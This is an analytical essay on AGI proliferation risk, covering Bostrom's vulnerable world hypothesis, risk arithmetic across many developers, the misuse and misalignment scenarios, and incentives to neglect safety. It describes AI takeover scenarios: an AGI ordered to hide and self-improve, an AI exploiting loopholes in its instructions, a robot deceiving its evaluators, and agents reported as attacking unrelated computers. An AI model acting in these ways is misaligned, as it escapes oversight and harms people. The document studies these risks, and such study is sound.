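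The comparison has weaknesses. The threshold of 10^25 operations is only about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and several followers barely crossed it. For many models, Epoch AI had to infer the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model of the same size as GPT-4 may also be less capable. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's largest Llama 3 model matched GPT-4's ability, but open models took more than a year to reach that point.

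Counting by size also misses followers who needed less compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, although DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the compute. Alibaba and Moonshot passed GPT-4's score in 2025 with models also well below the line. Counting by capability would therefore remove some early followers and add later ones.

The developers on the list are large corporations, well-funded start-ups and a state oil company. They arrived quickly enough to support Yudkowsky's estimate of how many actors would follow, but they are much stronger than the ever weaker actors he expects in time. Weak actors have so far obtained GPT-4's abilities by renting or downloading models.

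### Would AGI spread as fast?

Most of these followers could use the leaders' models while they built their own. If the first developer of AGI kept it internal, or sold access only to selected customers, rivals would have no outputs to train on, so distillation would stop. Independent rediscovery would also be slower, because rivals could not examine what the system does. It is hard to estimate how much time this would add, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of followers' current progress comes from distillation.

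Internal use also distorts the measured lags, which run from one public release to the next. Suppose a leader uses a new model privately for six months, then releases it, and a follower matches it four months later. The measured lag is four months, but the leader had the capability ten months before the follower. Followers can keep their best models private too, so a leader can't be sure its lead is that long.

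Compute may matter more than any of this. Epoch AI suspects that the lag of Chinese and open models has stayed fairly stable because the gap in compute has too. The compute gap may widen over the next two or three years, as US companies build far larger data centres and export controls limit China's supply of chips. The essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. But a careless developer doesn't have to compete there to pose a threat, because it only needs enough capability to be dangerous.

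AI that speeds up AI research could leave followers further behind. Leading companies can run more copies of better models to help their own researchers, and Epoch AI expects this effect to become important within a few years. If such a system triples the leader's pace for the six months before a rival has an equivalent, the leader makes eighteen months of ordinary progress. But if the rival's research speeds up just as much once it has its own system, it still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. The lag in months grows only if followers get less of a boost, perhaps because they have fewer chips on which to run the AI. Otherwise, the leader has a much stronger system than its rivals but no extra time before one of them crosses the danger level.

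## Does technology put the power to destroy civilisation in ever more hands?

Cheaper training and short lags may be one case of a more general pattern, in which technical progress lets more and more people cause great destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that technology policy has been especially careful or wise.

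### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

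In this imagined history Szilard cannot keep the secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing if he won't explain why, and explaining spreads the dangerous knowledge. If a government closes its physics departments, every dismissed physicist wonders why, and some work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Confiscating the materials is about as hard, because glass and metal are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious blow up many cities, people abandon others, and the state enforces a ban on the materials with constant surveillance and executions on the spot.

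A laboratory that discovered how to build AGI might face Szilard's dilemma about whether to keep the discovery secret, but at first nobody could build AGI from household materials. A training run would cost far more than those materials even if its price fell to $1 million.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's precise version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world in that condition has three features:

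- **Weak preventive policing.** States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do illegal things, even things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- **Weak global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

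Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths today and, as a share of population, is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and a catastrophe that most people survived could justify them too.

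The proliferation argument's first premise, that one unaligned AGI could kill everyone, is stronger than Bostrom's hypothesis. If an AGI could kill a billion people but not everyone, the premise would be false, but Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true.

### Which kind of vulnerability would AGI be?

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well AGI fits each.

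| Type | What goes wrong | Fit with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | Destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | Good for deliberate misuse, poor for accidents |
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to act in ways that do so | Good for a race between leading developers |
| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | Poor if a single AGI is enough |
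| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | A technology carries a hidden risk that its well-meaning users overlook | Good only if the developers would have gone ahead even after coordinating |

The easy nukes example depends on people who want destruction, but someone could build an unaligned AGI without wanting any. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe. He was more worried about people who would press it because they were confident that it did something else. His example was a team that assembles algorithms until they work, without deeply understanding the result, and believes the AI will be friendly.

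Such a team resembles the physicists in the "surprising strangelets" case, whose experiment unexpectedly turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. But Bostrom reserves that category for cases of bad luck, in which the people involved would have judged the benefits worth the risk even if they had coordinated perfectly. A developer who hurries because a rival is six months behind doesn't meet that condition.

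Bostrom has an example that fits the hurried developer better. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project scientist, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But nuclear scientists miscalculated the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom then imagines that careful calculation had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but would have feared that Hitler would not. He classes this case as "safe first strike", because incentives drive the actors to take the risk. In a note he applies the same reasoning to AI, where a leading developer might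 have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

That describes the early part of the proliferation argument, when there are a few rich competitors. In the later part there are many actors, as in "easy nukes", but most of them have ordinary motives. None of Bostrom's types covers this combination exactly. The dangerous people are no longer a tiny fraction of humanity, because anyone with enough money and too much confidence could be one. But careless builders do not want a catastrophe, so evidence that their system is dangerous might stop them, though it would not stop a member of the apocalyptic residual.

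How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation also depends on how much damage one incident does. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. Civilisation probably survives if the project produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but if it produces a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere is enough to destroy civilisation. On Yudkowsky's view, AGI would be like the pathogen, so it could count as a black ball while it was still quite hard to build.

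### Moore's law of mad science

An older joke turns the same concern into a trend, in which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every 18 months. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* credits this "Moore's law of mad science" to Yudkowsky and treats it as a tongue-in-cheek tribute to Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who predicted steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The joke was circulating by October 2015, when readers of the security blog Schneier on Security (2015) quoted it and argued about it.

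Nobody has measured such a threshold, but the joke illustrates how even a slow, steady fall in the required skill can very rapidly increase the number of people who have it. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 30,000 scores above 160 and about one in 260 above 140. If the threshold started at 160, it would reach 140 after 30 years, and the number of people above it would have grown about 120-fold.

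Several of the blog's readers thought that IQ was the wrong measure. One wrote that a person could probably learn from the internet how to build a nuclear bomb but could not get the materials. Another saw no direct relation between intelligence and the ability to cause widespread destruction, because an attacker must also organise people who may turn against the plan. In the law's favour, the same commenter noted that experts sell finished components for malicious software, so a buyer needs only money and enough understanding to combine them. Downloadable AI models can lower the skill threshold in much the same way, since users don't need to know how to train them.

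### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose n actors can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of doing so in any year. One actor gets through one year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. For the world to get through t years, this has to happen n × t times, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The table shows the result over ten years.

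| Annual risk per actor | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Twenty actors with an annual risk of 0.1% each are together about as dangerous as one actor with an annual risk of 2%, because the total risk depends almost entirely on the product of annual risk, number of actors and years. To keep the ten-year risk from twenty actors below 10%, each would have to hold its annual risk to about 1 in 1,900. If the number of actors grows over the period, the number of actors multiplied by years is replaced by the total of actor-years. Starting with one actor and adding another each year gives 55 actor-years in a decade and, at 2% a year for each actor, a total risk of 67%.

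Bostrom points out in a note that when each actor might act independently, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. He connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", which can affect even people who share the same goals. If twenty well-meaning laboratories each judge whether their AGI is safe to switch on, and their judgements vary by chance, the most optimistic laboratory effectively makes the decision.

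Halving the number of actors reduces the risk by much less than half. If each actor poses a 2% risk a year, going from twenty actors to ten reduces the ten-year risk only from 98% to 87%. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the apocalyptic residual by different reasoning. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of such people lowers that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes 5% to 10% of the risk, the range he gives.

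All of these figures assume that the actors' risks are independent, but AGI developers might share methods and therefore mistakes. Suppose that everyone uses the same alignment method and that there is a 50% chance it is sound. If it is sound, nobody causes a catastrophe, and if it isn't, each actor has a 4% chance of causing one each year. Each actor's average annual risk is still 2%, but the total ten-year risk is now about 44% with five actors and 50% with twenty. Going from five actors to twenty adds 6 percentage points of risk, compared with 34 when the risks are independent. The more correlated the risks are, the less stopping latecomers reduces the total risk, and the more that risk depends on whether the shared method works.

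Using a single value of p also hides differences between actors. If nineteen careful developers each carry a risk of 0.1% a year and one reckless developer carries 10%, the combined ten-year risk is 71%. Without the reckless developer, it is 17%. Stopping that one project would then be enough, provided that someone could identify it.

The risk would also not stay constant for ten years. A frightening accident at one laboratory might make the others more careful, while a race might make them all less careful. And because there is no observed frequency for estimating p for AGI, the formula can show how quickly risks accumulate but not that a catastrophe is likely.

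### Is the threshold falling?

Biology offers the most direct test of whether AI lowers the skill needed for a destructive act. In a randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main outcome between those who had AI help and those who did not.

The trial counts against the idea that the chatbots of the time could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate effect. If the two groups were equal in size and AI help doubled novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 people would detect a significant difference only about 40% of the time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are more than a year behind the best current ones.

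Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such help would make attackers who already have money and skilled staff more dangerous without necessarily increasing their number, so it does not show that an attack now takes less money or skill.

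The clearest sign that destructive power is becoming easier to obtain comes from hacking, where the AI Security Institute found that open models were only months behind the best closed ones. Attackers already use cheaper tools for extortion. Bostrom mentions hackers who disabled a city's public services for ransom, and thinks some of the same motives would operate if nuclear weapons were easy to make. But he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon than a computer virus, and breaking into a network falls far short of devastating civilisation.

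AI might also lower the threshold indirectly, by speeding up the invention of other weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a survey by the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the risks of very rapid AI progress.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is drifting towards easy nukes. Some history supports him. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, yet no group outside a government is believed ever to have had any nuclear weapon. Only nine states have them, largely because fissile material is hard to make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and sought both nuclear and biological weapons.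 Its attempts at biological attack failed, and its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed just over a dozen people.

In each of these cases, something other than knowledge stood in the way, such as a lack of rare materials or practical skill, or the difficulty of keeping a large conspiracy together. A copied AI model would remove some of these obstacles, because it needs no rare material beyond the chips it runs on and could supply skill that the group lacks. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence about AGI than about bombs and biological weapons, but it does show that people who predicted easy destruction have often overlooked the remaining obstacles.

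### The price of protection

If the world is vulnerable, Bostrom sees only two general remedies: policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to restrain any state. He counts ending technological development altogether as an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but thinks this would not be enough where attackers have a permanent advantage over defenders.

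He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might require. Everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He calls the necklace a "freedom tag" so that readers notice how easily a government could abuse it.

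The dangers he names are serious. Surveillance of this kind could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better alternative. Even a system that a state builds and leaves switched off makes tyranny easier for whoever later turns it on. If that tyranny became permanent, it could destroy much of what the system was meant to protect. Hanson also warned against relying too heavily on governance to guard against extreme scenarios.

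Bostrom replies that waiting is also risky, because states would need years to build such a system but might have only days between discovering a vulnerability and suffering the consequences. Governments have known about the danger of nuclear war for decades without removing it. He also notes that the hypothesis does not strictly require a world government, since one superpower could be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. In the proliferation argument, the first developer with an aligned AGI has that role, so everything Bostrom says about the abuse of such power also applies to that developer.

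He does not say that anyone should take the role. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees it as one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, with a weight roughly proportional to its probability, and leaves open whether opposing reasons outweigh it. He suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, such as tracking key equipment and screening laboratory staff. For AGI, the equivalent would be to monitor large data centres instead of people, at least while training requires such centres.

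## Is the danger misaligned AI or people who misuse aligned AI?

The proliferation argument has two versions, which differ in how a world with many AGI projects could end in disaster. In the misalignment version, a later project fails to make its AI do what its builders intend and loses control of it. In the misuse version, every project's AI does what its owner intends, but some owner orders it to do something terrible.

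The two versions are easy to confuse because both imply that somebody must stop the later projects. The distinction is old. The Future of Life Institute (2015) mentioned that oppressive governments could use superintelligent systems for large-scale violence, but called such risks fairly separate from the problem of controlling the systems. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, makes a similar division between the technical problem of control and the political problem of coordination. If humanity coordinated perfectly, it could manage for a while without solving control, because everyone would refrain from risky experiments. But solving control would not make coordination unnecessary, because even if every AGI obeyed its owner, the world would still lack institutions to stop a person, company or government from abusing one.

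### Obedient AGIs in many hands

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) is the fullest statement of the misuse version. Herd, who works on alignment, thinks people can solve it, at least in the sense of building an AGI that follows its owner's instructions. The alternative is an AGI with good values of its own, which would refuse a vicious order. He expects the obedient kind to come first because it looks easier to build and lets people correct mistakes. People who run AGI projects also tend to like power and to prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole.

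Herd assumes that AI improves fairly gradually, so the first AGI can't build nanomachines that melt the world's GPUs. To stop all rivals, its owner would have to hack into and sabotage their projects, then monitor the world for new ones. That might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not have the nerve to try. If nobody tries, the number of AGIs grows, and before long they can improve themselves without human help.

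Sooner or later, some owner will tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build self-replicating factories somewhere remote, underground or even off Earth, and develop weapons that nobody else has. If the factories doubled their output every month, an owner who started six months before anyone else would have 64 times the capacity of the next owner to start.

### Why the first to attack might win

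Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if nobody betrays than if everyone does. Players who meet repeatedly can punish a betrayal in the next round, but Herd expects only one round here because a successful attacker would leave nobody able to retaliate.

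He gives no payoffs, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative. The ruthless owner wants sole control above all, while the decent owner would rather live in peace.

| Owner's choice | What the others do | Result | Value to a ruthless owner | Value to a decent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Nobody attacks | Peace and shared benefits | 60 | 100 |
| Attack | Nobody else attacks | Probable victory | 100 | 60 |
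| Attack | Somebody else attacks too | War, with a small chance of winning | 10 | 10 |
| Hold back | Somebody else attacks | Defeat | 0 | 0 |

The ruthless owner gains by attacking whether or not anyone else attacks. The decent owner's best choice depends on how much they trust others not to attack. If q is the probability that nobody else attacks, holding back is worth 100q and attacking is worth 60q + 10(1 − q), so the decent owner holds back as long as q is above 20%.

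That condition is easy to meet when there are few owners. But if each of the others has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that none of them attacks is 59% with five others and below 20% with sixteen. At that point even a decent owner strikes first, out of fear. So only ruthless owners are strictly in a prisoner's dilemma, but decent owners start to behave as if they were in one too as the number of owners grows.

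In the discussion below the post, Herd came to see this difference in character as the biggest problem. Decent people hesitate to order mass destruction, so the worst owner tends to move first and end up controlling the future. One commenter was more hopeful because every owner would have a superhuman adviser. If a fight was likely to end in disaster and cooperation offered most owners something better, their AIs would tell them so. Such advice might calm a decent owner, but with the payoffs above, an honest adviser would tell a ruthless owner to attack. An agreement to share the gains from AGI could help more, because owners would gain more from peace. Herd thought it might stabilise relations among a few owners, but not once teenagers and "other malcontents" had AGIs too.

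The dilemma disappears if the first attacker usually loses. Another commenter suspected that this would be the case, because defenders could also expand exponentially. Herd replied that decent owners would be reluctant to turn the Moon into an arms factory, and that releasing a lot of energy somewhere is much easier than building something that can withstand it.

### The ways out, and a change of mind

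Herd considers several ways to avoid the disaster. A few AGI owners with similar values might act together to prevent further AGIs, and he has some hope for this, especially if political pressure starts early. Deterrence and nonproliferation agreements have so far kept a similar standoff over nuclear weapons from ending in war, but only nine countries have those weapons. A coalition of AGIs could keep the whole world under surveillance, perhaps with encryption that protects privacy, though he doesn't know whether that is possible. Fear of the disaster might also make people work harder to prevent it.

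He thought none of the commenters' suggestions would work. He concluded that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless those AIs found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

Within two days of posting, he had also come to think the danger was so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at considerable risk. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium on new AGIs, use as little force as possible to uphold it, and share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments. They could then use their obedient AGI to work out how to build one with good values.

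The original scenario was a warning about what follows if nobody acts. The revised one predicts that somebody will, which requires the first owners of AGI to dare to act, as Herd had doubted they would. A commenter gave reasons to keep doubting it, noting that a pivotal act would be illegal, that AI companies generally obey the law, and that neither hints nor leaks suggested any of them was planning one. The United States did not stop the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb, even though that might have preserved an American monopoly. This evidence dates from 2024 and concerns people who did not yet have an AGI, so it is a weak guide to how they would behave with one. Herd had already called it naive to expect governments not to seize such power while they could.

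### When the builder's motives hardly matter

In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, the danger doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers must get alignment right on their first attempt at a dangerous level of capability, because a serious mistake at that level would leave nobody alive to try again. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone whether a company or a military built it, and whether its builders lived under a democracy or a dictatorship. MIRI therefore rejects the idea that the right people need to build it before the wrong people do.

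On this view, the builder's wishes don't affect the danger because present methods can't transfer them to the machine. Developers can train an AI to behave in certain ways, but they don't know how to give it a particular lasting goal, so MIRI thinks they can't yet cause even a disaster in which an AI fulfills a careless wish. A dictator who orders a superintelligence to conquer the world and a charity that orders it to cure cancer would be equally dangerous.

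Herd and MIRI agree about how much power such a system would give whoever controlled it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon accepted that someone who really had a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Herd and MIRI disagree about whether the builder of a superintelligence would control it.

The proliferation argument assumes that the leader has an aligned AI. This is a difficulty for the misalignment version, because followers could in principle use the leader's solution. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing simple ideas that work, and writes that with its help "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". If the leader gave such a textbook away, only followers who ignored it, couldn't afford to apply it or were in too much of a hurry would still pose a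 threat. Sharing the solution wouldn't remove the threat in the misuse version, because a malicious owner would be glad to have an AI that reliably obeys.

### Remedies that work against one danger

Suppose three owners have AGI, and each has a 20% chance of losing control of it and a 1% chance of deliberately ordering a catastrophe. If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 50%. If a published alignment method cuts each owner's chance of losing control to 2%, the total risk falls to about 9%.

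But the method could also increase the number of owners. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped to start a race towards superintelligence. In the earlier numerical example, 24 owners with the improved method would bring the total risk back to 52% and raise the chance of a deliberate catastrophe from 3% to 21%.

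If the extra owners would have appeared anyway, this is not an argument against publishing. With 24 owners and no alignment method, the total risk is over 99%. Anyone who believes AGI will spread regardless therefore has good reason to publish a cheap and reliable method, even though it also helps malicious owners.

Screening users can prevent some misuse but does little about misalignment. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A developer who controls access can refuse. If the AI is misaligned, however, the system itself is the threat, even when every customer is well-meaning and passes the check. Screening also misses the people Herd worries about most, who own an AGI instead of renting one. Nielsen expects national militaries to reject restrictions on what their AI may tell them. He also argues that owners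 of open-weight models can remove safeguards cheaply, citing the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Having few owners reduces both dangers, but it also gives them enormous power and leaves hardly anyone to restrain them. Bengio would require the organisations that build such systems to share their governance with outside parties and give trusted researchers controlled access to the code. Nielsen goes further and thinks people who want to reduce the risk should usually build up institutions and defences outside the AI companies, since most alignment work makes those companies more powerful.

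This objection is more serious if the danger is misuse than if it is misalignment. When the alternative is a misaligned AI that kills everyone, even a rather bad monopoly may look tolerable. But if the danger is people misusing aligned AI, the monopolist is one of the people the remedy was meant to guard against, and now has no rivals.

### Cases that belong to both

Nielsen thinks the distinction between misaligned and misused AI matters less than the destructive power that AI confers, whether people or runaway machines wield it. He complains that the emphasis on runaway machines leads people who find them implausible to dismiss the risk altogether. Some cases are also hard to classify as either misalignment or misuse.

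Suppose a careless owner orders an AGI to end all cyberattacks, and it shuts down the internet. Bengio describes how this could happen. The owner gives the AI a goal and safety instructions in ordinary language. If the AI can't reach the goal without violating some reasonable reading of the instructions, it looks for a reading that permits what it needs to do, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. An AI that exploits the wording against its owner's wishes is misaligned, even if it seems obedient. But if the owner saw and approved the plan, forgetting that hospitals use the internet, the AI was aligned and the owner was at fault.

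If the owner would have withdrawn the order after seeing the plan and its foreseeable results, an AI that explains its plans and asks before acting would have prevented the disaster. Only somebody else, such as a regulator or a second person whose consent the system requires, could stop an owner who would have gone ahead anyway. Screening for malice would not catch either kind of owner.

Suppose a malicious owner takes an open model, trains away its refusals and orders it to hide and improve itself, and after many rounds of improvement it stops obeying. This starts as misuse and becomes misalignment. Denying the owner access would have prevented it, but a published alignment method might not have. The owner has every reason to preserve the AI's obedience and remove only its refusals, but if training instils both together, removing one may damage the other. Herd would be shocked if the training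 used on current models produced lasting alignment in systems smarter than people. The attacker in his scenario therefore takes a large risk of losing control, because the AI has to remain obedient while it rebuilds itself in secret.

Bengio points out that a small minority of people would welcome rule by AI and could deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself. An owner with more ordinary ambitions would want to stay in charge, so doubts about alignment could deter that owner from attacking. In the table above, a ruthless owner who is sure that nobody else will attack values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If the owner has only a 50% chance of keeping control of the AI, and losing control is worth zero, attacking is worth at most 50 and peace is the better choice. If alignment methods raise that chance above 60%, attacking becomes worthwhile again.

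## Who would build AGI once it is cheap, and why would some build it unsafely?

As AGI gets cheaper, new builders could afford it, roughly in order from the companies that train today's leading models down to individuals. Suppose, as before, that the first dangerous system costs $1 billion to train and that the price falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. The budgets in the table are guesses, chosen to show how long each builder might have to wait.

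| Candidate | Assumed budget for training | Wait | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | $1 billion or more | none | High, except for models they keep internal |
| Rival states | $1 billion or more | none | Large data centres are visible, their purpose is not |
| Well-funded start-ups | $500 million | 6 months | High, because they need investors and customers |
| Open-source groups | $100 million | 1.6 years | High until release, then nobody can see the users |
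| Smaller states | $50 million | 2.1 years | Moderate |
| Criminal groups | $5 million | 3.7 years | Low |
| Individuals | $50,000 | 6.9 years | Very low |

The last two rows are probably too generous. Criminal groups and individuals could not pay the $50 million assumed earlier for data, salaries and trial runs, so they would have to obtain and alter someone else's system, which costs very little. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) puts the cost of producing a leading model at tens of millions of dollars. But someone who already had the weights needed only hundreds of dollars and consumer hardware to adapt a copy to their own ends.

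### What each candidate would gain

For the leading laboratories, the main prize is money. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that might value it at more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

States want military and political advantage, and fear that a rival will get it first. President Trump rejected a slowdown that month, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the same proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. States have accepted shared dangers for an advantage before. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that somebody down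 the chain of command might do something foolish. A state's AGI project would also be hard to recognise, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one running an existing model for users.

Start-ups have to grow fast enough to satisfy their investors. Some have budgets that few governments would match for an AGI project. For example, xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Open-source groups want users, reputation and independence from the big companies.

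Smaller states also want independence, and they got a new reason for it in June 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners and lifted the ban only a couple of weeks later. A government that relies on rented American AI could lose access just as suddenly.

Criminals want tools for theft and extortion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them, sometimes for under $50 a run. A gang that wants this ability has little reason to build a general intelligence when it can steal or download a model that is good enough. Criminal groups have already stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed.

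Individuals might build unsafe AGI out of curiosity, ambition or a grievance. They are by far the largest group of potential builders and the hardest to watch, but unless the other costs fall too, they will be modifying systems that larger organisations built. The first carelessly built AGI is therefore much more likely to come from a company or a government.

### Why a capable builder might neglect safety

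Some builders don't believe in the danger. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that safety is an engineering matter and that people can control AI systems because people build them, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also says companies should not release products they aren't confident are safe. Someone with this view may guard against ordinary faults but spend nothing on preventing a loss of control, because they don't expect one.

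Competition can push even a worried builder to take risks. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states race to deploy a new technology, and in each period each state can deploy it or wait until it is better understood. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but makes a shared disaster more likely. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that doesn't much mind its rival winning prefers to wait. A competitor is dangerous when it is hostile and close behind, because it can win only by taking more safety risks, and this may push the leader to take more risks too.

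If that result carries over to AGI, the most worrying followers are the strong ones who arrive within months. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and its model has only two players, so the result may not hold for twenty.

The alignment tax is the extra money, extra time or loss of performance involved in building a system safely. The extra time is likely to matter most. At the rate in the table, a developer who must spend 10% more on alignment waits less than a month for falling prices to offset the increase, and even a doubling of the cost adds only six months. But cheaper chips don't shorten the months of verification, during which a less careful rival can overtake the developer.

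Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in September 2026 that any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. In effect, he claimed that the alignment tax is negative. This is a good argument about faults that customers notice, but a customer can't tell whether an obedient assistant would stay obedient if it became capable of escaping control. Guest and colleagues agree that the same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful, which gives companies strong reasons to pay for them. They would direct public money to the work that mainly reduces large-scale risks, because companies are more likely to neglect it.

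Developers may also lack the skill to notice such a problem. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A small team with few specialists would be more likely to miss a subtler deception, but skill and money don't guarantee safety. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task, according to The New Indian Express's account of an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Outlook India reports that Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

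Ideology can lead people to reject precautions they are able to take. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that the power of advanced AI should be broadly distributed instead of concentrated in a few companies or governments (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Many careful people share his concern about concentrated power, but someone who feels it strongly enough may treat every safety restriction as a grab for power and release a dangerous system on principle. The small minority who would welcome rule by AI are harder to dissuade, since proof that a system was uncontrollable might encourage them.

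### The dangerous valley

A builder may understand the risk and accept it because other people would suffer most of the harm. Guest and colleagues describe how this can make partial progress in alignment harmful. Even a selfish developer will not deploy an obviously unsafe system, because a disaster would ruin the developer too. If the system is very safe, the developer deploys it and society benefits. Guest and colleagues call the range between these cases a dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for society.

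Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion from a system and lose $100 billion, everything it is worth, in a catastrophe. Society as a whole would gain $50 billion and lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe. The developer comes out ahead on average if the probability of catastrophe is below 10%, but society does only if the probability is below 0.5%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Does it deploy? | Expected result for society |
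|---|---|---|---|
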